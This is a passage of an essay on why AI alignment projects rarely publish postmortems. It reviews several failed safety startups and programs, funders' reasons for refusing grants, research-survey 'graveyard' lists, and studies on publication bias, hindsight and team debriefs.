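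In early 2026, Mehta made a final effort to finish the application and score well on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR (formerly ARC Evals). A score of 1 matches the reference solution. In a month, with about $30,000 of computing, he raised his system's average from 0.547 to 1.624. He was fairly excited, because the model he was using was already several months old.

The score is hard to interpret, though. Mehta excluded outliers, and the system did significantly better than the reference solution on only three of the seven tasks. Some of the gain came from repairing faults in his own setup. He also used the same tasks to improve the system and to score it, and he reported no results on new ones.

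The application went worse. In mid-February, Mehta showed it to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it. He was burnt out and decided to continue only if someone funded him. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was interested in an organisation that would automate the replication of research, so he sent it a one-year budget of $1 million. The funder declined, citing his lack of research experience.

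With hindsight, Mehta would have spent the money on RE-Bench six to ten months earlier and ignored the platform, because outsiders can understand a benchmark score. He thought he had been doing three jobs at once: building an organisation, doing research engineering and running cloud infrastructure. He wrote that perhaps he should not have founded an organisation at all.

Mehta's postmortem is mostly about losing co-founders and failing to raise money, neither of which was among the four likely causes of failure that Coordinal Research listed in its 2025 funding pitch. Those were that AI models might be too weak, computing might cost too much, researchers might not adopt the tools, or the tools might help people build more powerful AI. The team was also confident that it could persuade larger funders within three months. It did have an adoption problem, but it had expected researchers to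 doubt that automation worked, whereas Mehta's friend got lost in the settings. The models improved so fast that other companies' tools overtook Mehta's.

### AISafety.com

An earlier startup, AISafety.com, came closer to answering a research question. *Retrospective*, by its founder Søren Elverlin (2023), describes a plan to use GPT-3 to automate office work for companies in exchange for data for alignment research. Elverlin noticed that GPT-3 failed at tasks that needed something like strategy. For example, a customer might ask for delivery by a date that the company would narrowly miss. A person would see the potential profit and bend the usual procedure, but Elverlin's team could not get GPT-3 to do so. He suspected that language models in general could not reason strategically, which would affect estimates of when they might become dangerous.

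Elverlin started with three colleagues in late 2021. He invested $55,000 of his own money and took no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made grants to many small AI safety projects, contributed $50,000. Elverlin put the chance of success at 20%.

In spring 2022, a large company agreed to pay $1,300 a month for a preliminary project, but the project did not produce the data he wanted. He was also doing far more of the work than his colleagues, which he later recognised as a warning sign. The company's automation department then placed itself between his software and its users and started a competing project.

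By mid-April 2023, after 18 months, Elverlin could see that the client would not commit. Microsoft was planning to build language models into Office, which would make it hard for him to make a profit. Experiments with GPT-4 also suggested that the failures he had been studying came from GPT-3's limited abilities. He stopped, and published his account within about a month.

The GPT-4 finding is evidence about the idea itself, because a claim about all language models is false if one of them is a clear exception. Promoting the idea better would not have changed that. But the evidence was informal, and Elverlin gave no test scores for either model. He wrote in his post that the effect "probably" did not reflect a real difference in strategic reasoning, then called his theory falsified in a reply to a reader.

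The reader had suggested doing the client's work by hand at first, to find out whether anyone would buy the service before he built it. Elverlin thought this might have been feasible and would plausibly have let him fail faster. Working by hand would have tested the business sooner, but he could hardly have answered the research question before he had access to GPT-4.

He also kept the startup quiet, because he strongly opposed making AI more capable and did not want to draw attention to useful applications. This made it harder to raise money and find customers, so part of the commercial failure came from a tradeoff he had chosen to make.

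### Five weeks on the hard part of alignment

*Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks* (Kabir Kumar, July 2025) invited applications for the Moonshot Alignment Program, hosted by Kumar's organisation AI Plans. Small teams would look for ways to get AI to do what people want, with strong evidence that the methods would still work on a superintelligent system. The programme was free and organised by eleven volunteers, who hoped to cover costs by selling tickets to a final poster session (from €5), job-fair booths and talk slots.

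In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, Kumar counts 298 applicants, about half with doctorates, but only about 15 participants. He blames the low turnout on a disorganised start, two weeks late. He had promised the first 300 applicants personal feedback, expecting to delegate it, but found that nobody else available could do it well. A teammate wrote software to rank the applicants, but fixing it took several days, and reviewing applicants by hand was faster. The guides to each research topic also required much more reading and mathematics than the team had expected.

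Next time, Kumar plans to promise feedback to only 50 people, allow at least three months for preparation, and start with a reading list instead of full guides. A reader pointed out that he could have started on time and sent the feedback a month after the programme.

The delay may explain less of the drop than Kumar thinks. The first stage of the application asked for little more than a CV, a choice of topics and an estimate of how likely applicants were to find ten hours a week. They then had to pass a test, join a team and submit a proposal. Many would probably have dropped out even without the delay. In *Sponsorships*, a document for potential backers, the organisers expected at least two teams, or about ten people, to keep working on the problem. They based this on a previous event with more than 150 sign-ups.

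The same document called the research guides "very actionable and useful" and predicted extremely high-quality research. Kumar later acknowledged that the guides had not been ready in time, and he did not report what the 15 participants produced. His account is useful to anyone organising a similar event, but it provides almost no evidence about whether five weeks is long enough to make progress on alignment. It is not strictly a closing report, since AI Plans continued.

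### Explanations that changed

RAISE, an attempt to create an online course on AI safety, had struggled to produce teaching materials several years earlier. More than 80 people volunteered to produce content, but most did not turn up consistently, so the founder began paying people instead. For the first year or so, the project could afford about one full-time worker on a low wage and never had more than two months' money in reserve. The founder spent nearly all his working time on administration. The team then moved into the EA Hotel, grew to about four full-time workers and quickly produced a first version.

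RAISE stopped in June 2019, after about two years. A major research organisation had declined to continue its support, and the LTFF had turned down an application. The founder was also tired and had begun to doubt that the course mattered as much as he had thought.

The lessons in *RAISE post-mortem* were mostly about resources. The founder advised others not to rely on volunteers, and to begin with savings, contacts and knowledge of the field. In November 2021 he added a note about AGI Safety Fundamentals, a new course from Cambridge that looked likely to succeed. RAISE had tried to write its own materials, whereas the Cambridge organisers used existing ones and could concentrate on teaching. He was surprised that this, rather than more money or more senior staff, was the main difference, and "honestly perplexed" that nobody around him had thought of using existing materials.

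Founders rarely get to compare their explanation with a second attempt. Here the comparison revealed an obvious alternative that was missing from the founder's original list of lessons, though it was not a controlled test, since the organisers and the year were different and he was judging the new course early. Nearly four years later, Kumar planned much the same remedy, a reading list, after his own team had struggled to write guides.

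Richard Möhn also revised his explanation, though he had no other attempt to compare with his own. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he described four years of trying to become an independent researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He needed about $5,000 a month. Paul Christiano funded him for nine months in 2019 and early 2020, but the LTFF and another fund then rejected his applications. In the original post, Möhn called funding the main requirement because it made everything else possible. He also thought that his results had not been good enough and that he had built too few relationships with people who could vouch for him.

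Two weeks later, Möhn added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results before he had learned the basics of machine learning. In December 2020, he wrote that starting with projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming languages, which already interested him, over machine learning. He dated each addition, so readers can see how his view changed. But a newcomer would draw different advice from each addition, and Möhn had made no new attempt that could show which was right.

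### What applicants know about refusals

Some of these projects ended after a funder rejected an application, but applicants often know little about why. Mehta's postmortem reports Coefficient Giving's reason. Two other reasons come from the EA Forum, where Thibodeau posts as jacquesthibs and Mehta answered a reader's objection.

| Project | Who refused | Reported reason | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
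| Coordinal | LTFF | It could not fund for-profit companies | jacquesthibs |
| Coordinal | Unnamed potential funder | No numerical estimate of the expected benefit | Mehta |
| Coordinal | Coefficient Giving | Too little research experience | Mehta |
| RAISE | LTFF and a research organisation | Good aim, but the course was not coming together | The founder, after asking |

The LTFF cited Coordinal's legal form, and Coefficient Giving cited Mehta's background. Neither funder is reported to have called automated safety research a bad idea. The RAISE founder got a more useful answer because he asked what version of the project funders would support.

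It is less clear whether leaving out the estimate was a mistake, since a number might have satisfied the funder without improving the project. Mehta had thought it meaningless to calculate how much his work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but later decided that pride had stopped him from making up the numbers. The reader urged him not to draw that lesson, arguing that arbitrary numbers are too imprecise to guide decisions. Mehta was sympathetic but replied that funders need some way to compare projects, and that the compromise would have been worth making.

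When Arkose, which encouraged professionals to work on AI safety, closed for lack of money, it reported "little to no feedback" from funders. JJ Hepburn, who founded AI Safety Support, observed that applicants may see that a similar project was funded a year earlier and not realise that the funder's standard has since risen. His group ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. When a reader asked for more of a postmortem in the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, the reply began by citing burnout and lack of funds.

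Mehta concluded from his experience that a small grant may do more harm than good by keeping a founder going without paying for the work. More than half of his $125,000 went on computing and contractors, and he estimated that the rest could support two people in the Bay Area for no more than six months. However, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a first grant of $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that grew, merged with another organisation and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund was promoting its own grant programme and picked an exceptional success, so the example doesn't show what usually happens, only that a sum close to Mehta's can be enough for some projects.

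The LTFF announced in 2026 that it was closing, partly because other funders had entered the field. EA Funds is launching a successor that aims to respond quickly and publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. These reports would help future applicants, but they would not tell rejected applicants like Möhn why they were turned down.

### Money troubles and technical faults

Redwood's classifier team blamed weak training examples and infrequent updates, and Barnes and Christiano blamed arguments whose flaws nobody could find. The founders of small projects mostly blamed money, overwork and competition. These explanations differ partly because the projects faced different problems. A salaried team can keep working until it runs into a technical obstacle, whereas Mehta was nearly ready to stop when he got his best results.

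Authors choose which causes to write about. Redwood's 2022 postmortem gave technical explanations, and Redwood's leaders didn't add inexperience and competition for recruits until 2026. Mehta's closing report, by contrast, has much more about funders and co-founders than about whether his system could do sound research on an unsolved problem. Technical explanations are also easier to check than explanations about funding. Another team can change the training method and rerun the experiment, but nobody can test how Mehta's project would have gone in 2025 with more money.

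His most general claim is that outside groups struggle to build useful safety tools because AI companies will build them anyway, and faster. Claude Code is good evidence of this for general programming tools. The evidence is weaker for specialised work, since Coefficient Giving was interested in having an outside organisation replicate research and objected only to Mehta's experience.

### Whether having less to protect makes authors franker

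Mehta, Elverlin and Möhn all disclosed costs, which Redwood, Google DeepMind and MIRI left out of their retrospectives. The three may have been more open because they had no organisation to defend, but their costs were also much easier to add up. A founder who pays the bills knows what a project cost, whereas a large team may have to divide salaries and computing among several projects. Kumar still had an organisation to run and was at least as blunt about his mistakes as the others, though he did not publish a total cost.

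After an organisation closes, the person writing about it still needs work or goodwill. Mehta listed at length the software he had built and the skills he had gained, and invited readers to get in touch. The founder of RAISE kept the research organisation's name private at its request. Mehta showed his draft to both former co-founders and told readers to assume the "standard reasons" for the splits. That was considerate, but he also advised founders to trust their instincts about co-founders, and readers cannot judge this advice without knowing what went wrong.

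## Why few are written: counts, stated reasons and studies from other fields

Closing reports like Mehta's seem to be rare in alignment research. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a 2023 survey of the field, criticized the lack of common knowledge about what people had abandoned and why. Nobody publishes a tally of retrospectives, so the two counts below are rough ones made for this report.

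### Ten posts out of 215

On 9 May 2026, LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* tag had 215 posts. Judging by their titles, ten of them, just under 5%, look back on technical alignment work or on the time a person or organisation spent doing it. Two more are borderline, one about the year after leaving MIRI and one about a five-month grant for learning alignment.

The ten retrospectives include Conjecture's, Elverlin's on AISafety.com and Möhn's on leaving the field. Others cover a doctorate in alignment, the history of a mathematical result called logical induction, and an attempt to steer Google's Gemini model. Only four titles mention a failure, a mistake or an ending.

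Another 23 posts under the tag are retrospectives on courses, fellowships, hackathons and conferences in AI safety. These are probably easier to write about than research projects. A course ends on a known date, its organisers can survey the participants, and they often need to persuade a funder to pay for the next one. Work on a research project can stop gradually, without anyone deciding that the project is over.

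The tag's count of ten is certainly too low, because tagging is voluntary. In a sample of seven accounts by people who did the work, all on LessWrong by May 2026, three had the tag (those by Conjecture, Elverlin and Möhn) and four did not (Redwood's classifier postmortem, Google DeepMind's update on sparse autoencoders, Barnes and Christiano's on debate, and MIRI's 2020 update). If three-sevenths of all such accounts have the tag, the total is about 23. Seven is a very small sample, though, and it is compatible with any total from a dozen to a hundred.

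Even a hundred retrospectives and postmortems over nine years would be few compared with the field's output. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has about 800 links, nearly all to work from a single year.

### What happened to the agendas

The yearly surveys that began in 2023 also list work that has stopped, under the heading "Graveyard". *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 survey, has 17 entries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has five, and Arb Research's 2025 edition has two.

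These lists are a better guide to what disappeared than a comparison of the active agendas, whose names change from year to year. The 2024 edition listed research on strange features of language models under "Eliciting model anomalies", and the 2025 edition called much the same subject "Model psychopathology". The 2025 edition also grouped work more by type of solution and less by the people leading it, so some groups lost their own headings even though they were still working.

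Of the 24 graveyard entries, 11 seem to have continued under another name, moved elsewhere or become part of something larger. For example, David Krueger's group in Cambridge is in the 2024 graveyard, but the same edition lists his group at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active. For five of the other 13, someone involved has publicly explained at least part of why the work ended.

| Work that stopped | Graveyard | Public explanation |
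|---|---|---|
| Redwood's interpretability research | 2023 | Shlegeris and Greenblatt's podcast, 2026 |
| A team of junior researchers at MIRI | 2023 | A published dialogue with team member Thomas Kwa, 2023 |
| The Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2024 | A final report by Anders Sandberg, 2024 |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | 2024 | Bourgon's strategy update, 2024 |
| OpenAI's earlier safety teams | 2024 | Statements by departing leaders, 2024 |

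No comparable explanation is well known for the other eight. They include market-making (a proposal by Evan Hubinger), EleutherAI's work on AI assistants for alignment research, and a project to automate the interpretation of network components. Some may have one in a forum comment or a talk, so five is a minimum.

The five explanations also differ in what they explain. Sandberg's describes the end of an institute that worked on many subjects, and gives little evidence of whether any particular line of alignment research had failed. The statements from OpenAI are partly about the company's priorities. One commenter on the 2024 survey recalled Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, saying that the company had not given the team the computing power it had publicly promised. Even if Leike was right, the shortage would not show whether the team's research plan was good.

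Some of the eight may not need a postmortem. Quantilizers, for example, are a mathematical proposal for AI systems that pick at random from good actions instead of always choosing the best. A researcher can publish such an idea and move on without abandoning a project. Others may become active again. The 2023 graveyard listed debate as a method that had changed its name, but Arb Research listed it as an active agenda in 2025, with six papers or posts. The 2024 survey found no public output that year from Anthropic's work on overseeing a model's written reasoning, but by 2025 many researchers across the field were working on monitoring such reasoning.

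Non-specialists compiled the surveys quickly, spending about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. The surveys also contain mistakes. A commenter on the 2025 edition pointed out that it listed three AE Studio outputs under titles that did not exist and cited a critique of the company's work that apparently did not exist either. The graveyards are reasonable evidence that work disappears without explanation, but not of how often this happens.

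### Too little time

People who write short retrospectives often cite lack of time. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed its shared office in Berkeley in March 2023. Oliver Habryka posted messages that he and his colleague Ben Pace had already written for the office's internal chat. He said that he might write a longer retrospective one day, but that the messages were easy to share.

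The messages took little extra work and still contain a lot of information. Habryka gave the office's monthly costs as $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors. At those rates, running it for the 20 months from August 2021 would have cost about $2.2 million. He estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the office. He also wrote that he had lost trust in the community it served and worried that much of his own work had been bad for the world.

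The office was not a research project, and the messages do not separate its results from Habryka's wider disillusionment. But they show that a useful retrospective can consist mostly of existing text. Google DeepMind's team similarly released short reports that it did not think would make a good paper.

A promise to write something later is less reliable. In August 2018, Geoff Anders, the founder of Leverage Research, a neighbouring organisation rather than an alignment group, said he planned to post something over the next month. Nearly a year later, after the group had disbanded, anonymoose (2019) asked on the EA Forum, in *Did Geoff Anders ever write a post about the performance of Leverage*, whether a postmortem existed, so that similarly ambitious projects could learn from it.

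Lack of time is hard to verify as a reason, and Habryka's own experience suggests that it is not the whole explanation. In a later discussion on LessWrong, a critic complained that MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a group that taught reasoning skills, had never properly examined their failures. Habryka replied that he had spent many hundreds of hours, "maybe 1000+ hours", on postmortem-like work about the community, or at least on calling for it. He said that most of the results were scattered through comments and hard to extract, and that the effort had mostly ended in disappointment.

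The critic replied that complaining about problems is different from building and testing explanations for them. Habryka pointed to one post in which he had tried to do the latter, but the critic thought it addressed a different problem. Another participant did not understand which failures the critic wanted a postmortem to cover. People can evidently spend a lot of time on this kind of work without agreeing on what question it should answer.

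### Results that do not seem worth a paper

Researchers may also decide that a disappointing result is not publishable. Social scientists have unusually good evidence about this because, in one case, a complete list of studies was available. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed up 221 studies from a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competition, so all the researchers had passed a review and all the experiments had been run.

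In the sample Franco and colleagues examined, about two-thirds of the studies that found no effect were never written up, compared with about 4% of those with strong results. When asked why, 26 researchers gave detailed answers, and 15 of them said they had dropped the project because they thought a null result could not be published, even if they found it interesting.

Most of these papers went unpublished because researchers gave up before writing them, not because journals rejected them. This suggests that a new venue for negative results will help only if researchers hear about it before they give up. The finding applies less directly to alignment, where anyone can post on a forum without a reviewer's approval and projects rarely end with a clean null result from a good test. But alignment work can stay private even when its author later thinks it contains useful warnings, as Greenblatt's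 unpublished experiments on "is" and "was" show.

The yearly surveys have the same limitation. Arb Research tries to include early-stage work that is hard to summarise, but admits that it mostly captures things "you can write a paper on already". It also leaves out the Google documents that researchers share privately. Some explanations are probably in those documents, which newcomers cannot read.

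### Reputation and funders

A bad result may embarrass a team in front of recruits, colleagues and funders. Shlegeris has said that Redwood felt it had to project strength while competing with Anthropic for staff. Habryka wrote in his office messages that several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts or threaten their authors with moderation, usually for reasons that seemed to be about reputation. The posts' subjects included whether OpenAI took alignment seriously. He said none of those people had first left a comment arguing against the post.

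He also thought that many people who claimed to do alignment research were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. If so, they would have good reason to keep quiet about its failures. This is one person's testimony, written when he felt alienated from the community, and he acknowledged that he might be rationalising a dislike of change. But he had access to requests that ordinary readers could not see.

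There is better evidence that people overestimate the damage to reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, gave scenarios to 281 published scientists. The scientists expected a failed replication to hurt a researcher's reputation more than it did among their peers. They also thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong after a failed replication than of one who did not.

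Scores on LessWrong give a similar impression. Half of the ten research retrospectives have at least 104 points, a measure of readers' votes, compared with 17% of the other posts under the tag. The comparison is crude, because several of the ten have well-known authors and people who expect a hostile reception may never post. Neither imagined scenarios nor forum votes involve grants, and a funder may admire a candid postmortem but still give the next grant to someone else. No comparable experiment has tested what alignment funders do.

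### Employers and secrecy

Some researchers cannot freely describe their work. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI soon said it would release former employees from these terms. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish work that might help competitors.

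Neither report shows that an employer blocked a particular alignment postmortem, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team published two self-critical accounts in 2025. A company may be more willing to report that a method failed than to release details of one that might help a rival. The harder cases are projects whose failure would reveal something about an unreleased model or embarrass the company, and outsiders are unlikely to learn about those projects.

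Readers also cannot easily tell when a company has fallen short of its aims if it has not published them. Arb Research found public alignment agendas for Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025 but none for OpenAI, where one researcher had offered his personal views. Readers could assess OpenAI's individual papers but not compare them with an official plan.

Secrecy for safety reasons has the clearest written justification, in MIRI's 2018 policy, but it does not explain much of the overall shortage of retrospectives. Few groups have adopted a policy as strict, and a MIRI employee said in 2025 that secrecy was not the main reason for the gaps in MIRI's own record.

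### Doubts that stay private

Researchers often stop believing a published result without telling anyone. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to publish statements about findings of their own that they no longer trusted. Its report, *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer and colleagues, 2021), contains 13 such statements.

The report also includes an anonymous survey of 316 researchers from several disciplines. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and fewer than a fifth of that group said their change of mind was on the public record. People with doubts were probably more likely to answer a survey on this subject, so the 44% may be too high for researchers in general. This bias is less likely to explain why so few doubts were on the public record, because that figure covers only researchers who reported having doubts.

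If alignment researchers behave the same way, readers should not take the absence of a correction as evidence that an author still believes a claim. Most researchers in the survey who doubted their own findings had not published a note like the one Redwood put at the top of its original announcement. But the survey covered published findings. Many alignment projects stop before producing any finding, so there may be nothing to correct and even less to prompt an explanation.

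*Hidden Failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) investigated why people keep failures to themselves, using five studies with 11 samples and 1,238 people in total. In a laboratory task designed so that failure provided more information than success, participants were still less willing to share what they had learned from failing. Teachers showed the same reluctance about their experiences at work, as did employees about their attempts to concentrate.

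Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach favour the explanation that people do not realise their failures contain useful information. If that is true of researchers, a general invitation to share failures may achieve little. Asking researchers which approaches they have ruled out, or what they would tell someone starting the same project, might work better.

The experimenters in the laboratory task knew that failure was informative, but an alignment researcher with an inconclusive result may be right to think that it teaches very little about the idea. An account of the project can still help others avoid the same mistakes in execution, such as Redwood's reliance on borderline examples.

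### Explanations made after the event

Even a willing author has trouble reconstructing a decision. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave small groups of students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to use the information in it to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Students who had not been told how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

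In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, and were largely unaware that knowing it had affected their answers.

The same thing could easily happen in a research postmortem. Once a method has failed, the early warnings look obvious, and the author may conclude that the team should have stopped months before. Readers can also blame a team unfairly for missing signs that were ambiguous at the time. The best protection is a record made before the result is known. Smith and colleagues had decided in advance what score would encourage them, which makes their later disappointment easier to trust. Shlegeris, by contrast, was looking back several years when he said that Redwood had decided too early, while the classifier project was still under way, that the work had gone well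 enough to start on interpretability too.

The analogy is limited because Fischhoff's students knew almost nothing about the war and had no notes of their own. A research team may have emails, experiment logs and dated plans, though these help only if the author goes back to them.

People also tend to explain results in ways that flatter themselves. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) pooled 266 studies of how people explain good and bad events. On average, people were more likely to attribute successes than failures to something lasting about themselves. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

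*Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) found a related pattern in companies' letters to shareholders, which are more like research organisations' strategy updates than laboratory tasks are. Companies blamed bad results on outside or uncontrollable causes more often than they credited good results to such causes. This need not be dishonest, since managers plan to succeed and, when they fail, naturally look for something they did not plan for.

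At first sight, many alignment postmortems do not fit this pattern. Kumar blamed his own disorganisation, and dmz listed Redwood's mistakes in detail. But blaming execution also protects the idea, so a reader should ask what each author may be trying to protect, such as a departing founder's reputation or a newly funded team's agenda.

The pooled studies mostly asked individuals about their own performance, often on short tasks. They are a reason to look for independent evidence when an explanation suits the person giving it, but they cannot show that a particular postmortem is biased.

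### Team debriefs

Teams seem to benefit from discussing their performance even if nobody else reads about it. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants. In a debrief, people discuss particular events from a task they have just done, to learn from them rather than to assign blame or rate anyone. People who debriefed performed about 25% better on average than those who did not, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in real and simulated settings. A facilitator and a clear structure seemed to make debriefs more effective.

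This is good evidence for holding a discussion at the end of a project, but weaker evidence for publishing a retrospective. Debriefs are common in medicine, aviation and the armed forces, where a crew may soon face a similar task and an instructor can measure whether it does better. A research team may never repeat its last project, and feedback on its next one may take years. The studies also measured gains for participants, while the main purpose of a published retrospective is to help others.

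A debrief might still make a public account more likely. The team would have notes made while memories were fresh, and someone could remove confidential details and post the rest. But people may say less if they expect their words to be made public. A team could agree beforehand to share nothing outside the group without everyone's consent, although any member could then block publication of the most useful parts.

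### Attempts to get more written

Machine-learning researchers have tried to make retrospectives a normal kind of publication. In 2019, Ryan Lowe, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, and several colleagues invited people to write candidly about their own past papers, such as by describing flaws, missing experiments or a change of mind about the conclusions. The organisers held workshops at NeurIPS in December 2019 and ICML in July 2020. The NeurIPS workshop in December 2020 also accepted surveys and meta-analyses.

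The series does not seem to have continued after that. The format was attractive because the original authors know best what they left out. But they had to spend time weakening a paper that was already helping their careers, in return for a workshop publication that would probably count for much less. The wider remit of the last workshop may mean that retrospectives alone were not enough to fill a programme, but the organisers could equally have wanted to reach more people.

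LessWrong's annual review does not depend on the original author. It began in late 2019 with posts from 2018. Each December, users start nominating posts from the previous calendar year. They then review them and vote on which have held up, with about a year's hindsight. Habryka's praise for Redwood's postmortem came from one of these reviews.

The review covers few retrospectives. As of May 2026, nine of the 215 posts on LessWrong's tag page had at least one review. None of those nine was among the ten posts on alignment research, although eight of the ten had already been eligible. This is not surprising, because the review is meant to find the best writing of a year. A modest write-up of a failed project is an unlikely candidate, even if somebody is about to repeat the project.

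Money could change the incentives, but the best-known prize in this community, a 2022 contest on the EA Forum, offered $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism, including its ideas and organisations. The contest encouraged people to examine others' work and did not specifically invite research teams to account for their own. EA Funds' planned quarterly reports would cover the funder's choices but not grantees' accounts of what happened next.

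A funder could instead withhold the last part of a grant until the grantee publishes a closing report. This would probably produce more reports, but every author would have a reason to please the funder. The reports might resemble the impact reports of training programmes, with good attendance figures and little about what went wrong. Paying regardless of what the report concluded would help, but only if grantees believed an unfavourable report would not count against them later.

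### The case against writing more

The main argument against more retrospectives is that they take time from research. Its strength depends on the size of the project. Redwood's classifier took at least four and a half person-years, or about 9,000 hours. If a careful postmortem took 80 hours and had even a 1% chance of stopping one other team from repeating the whole project, it would save 90 hours on average, more than it took to write.

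For a project that took one person two weeks, the same postmortem would take as long as the project did. A short note makes more sense. If it takes four hours to write, it needs only a 5% chance of preventing one repetition of the project to make up for that time.

Readers also spend time on a postmortem. If 500 people each spend ten minutes on a post that took 80 hours to write, they add another 83 hours, which roughly doubles the total time. Counting all of those hours as a loss is too harsh, because most readers choose to read the post and may learn something besides whether to repeat the project. The calculation also overstates the time a postmortem saves, because few people are likely to copy an obscure project in full.

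More retrospectives could also do harm. A vivid account of one failed attempt may discourage people from retrying an idea that deserves another attempt, particularly if they mistake an inconclusive result for a negative one. A long list of lessons might also make a failed project look more productive than it was. One commenter raised a similar concern about *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, saying it should not be published because its sheer length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress.

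Expecting projects to publish an account could be useful even if few people read it. In the LessWrong discussion about MIRI and CFAR, one participant said that people who know they will have to justify their choices after a failure have a good reason to choose sensibly in the first place. That benefit would come during the project, so counting only the hours readers save would miss it. It would also depend on every project being expected to publish an account, and hardly anyone expects that now.

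The easiest improvement would be to collect reasons from people who never intend to write a postmortem. In 2025, before moving an agenda to its lists of silent or inactive work, Arb Research in most cases contacted people involved to check whether it had missed any output. It could ask them in the same message why the work had stopped, and print a one-sentence answer beside each entry.
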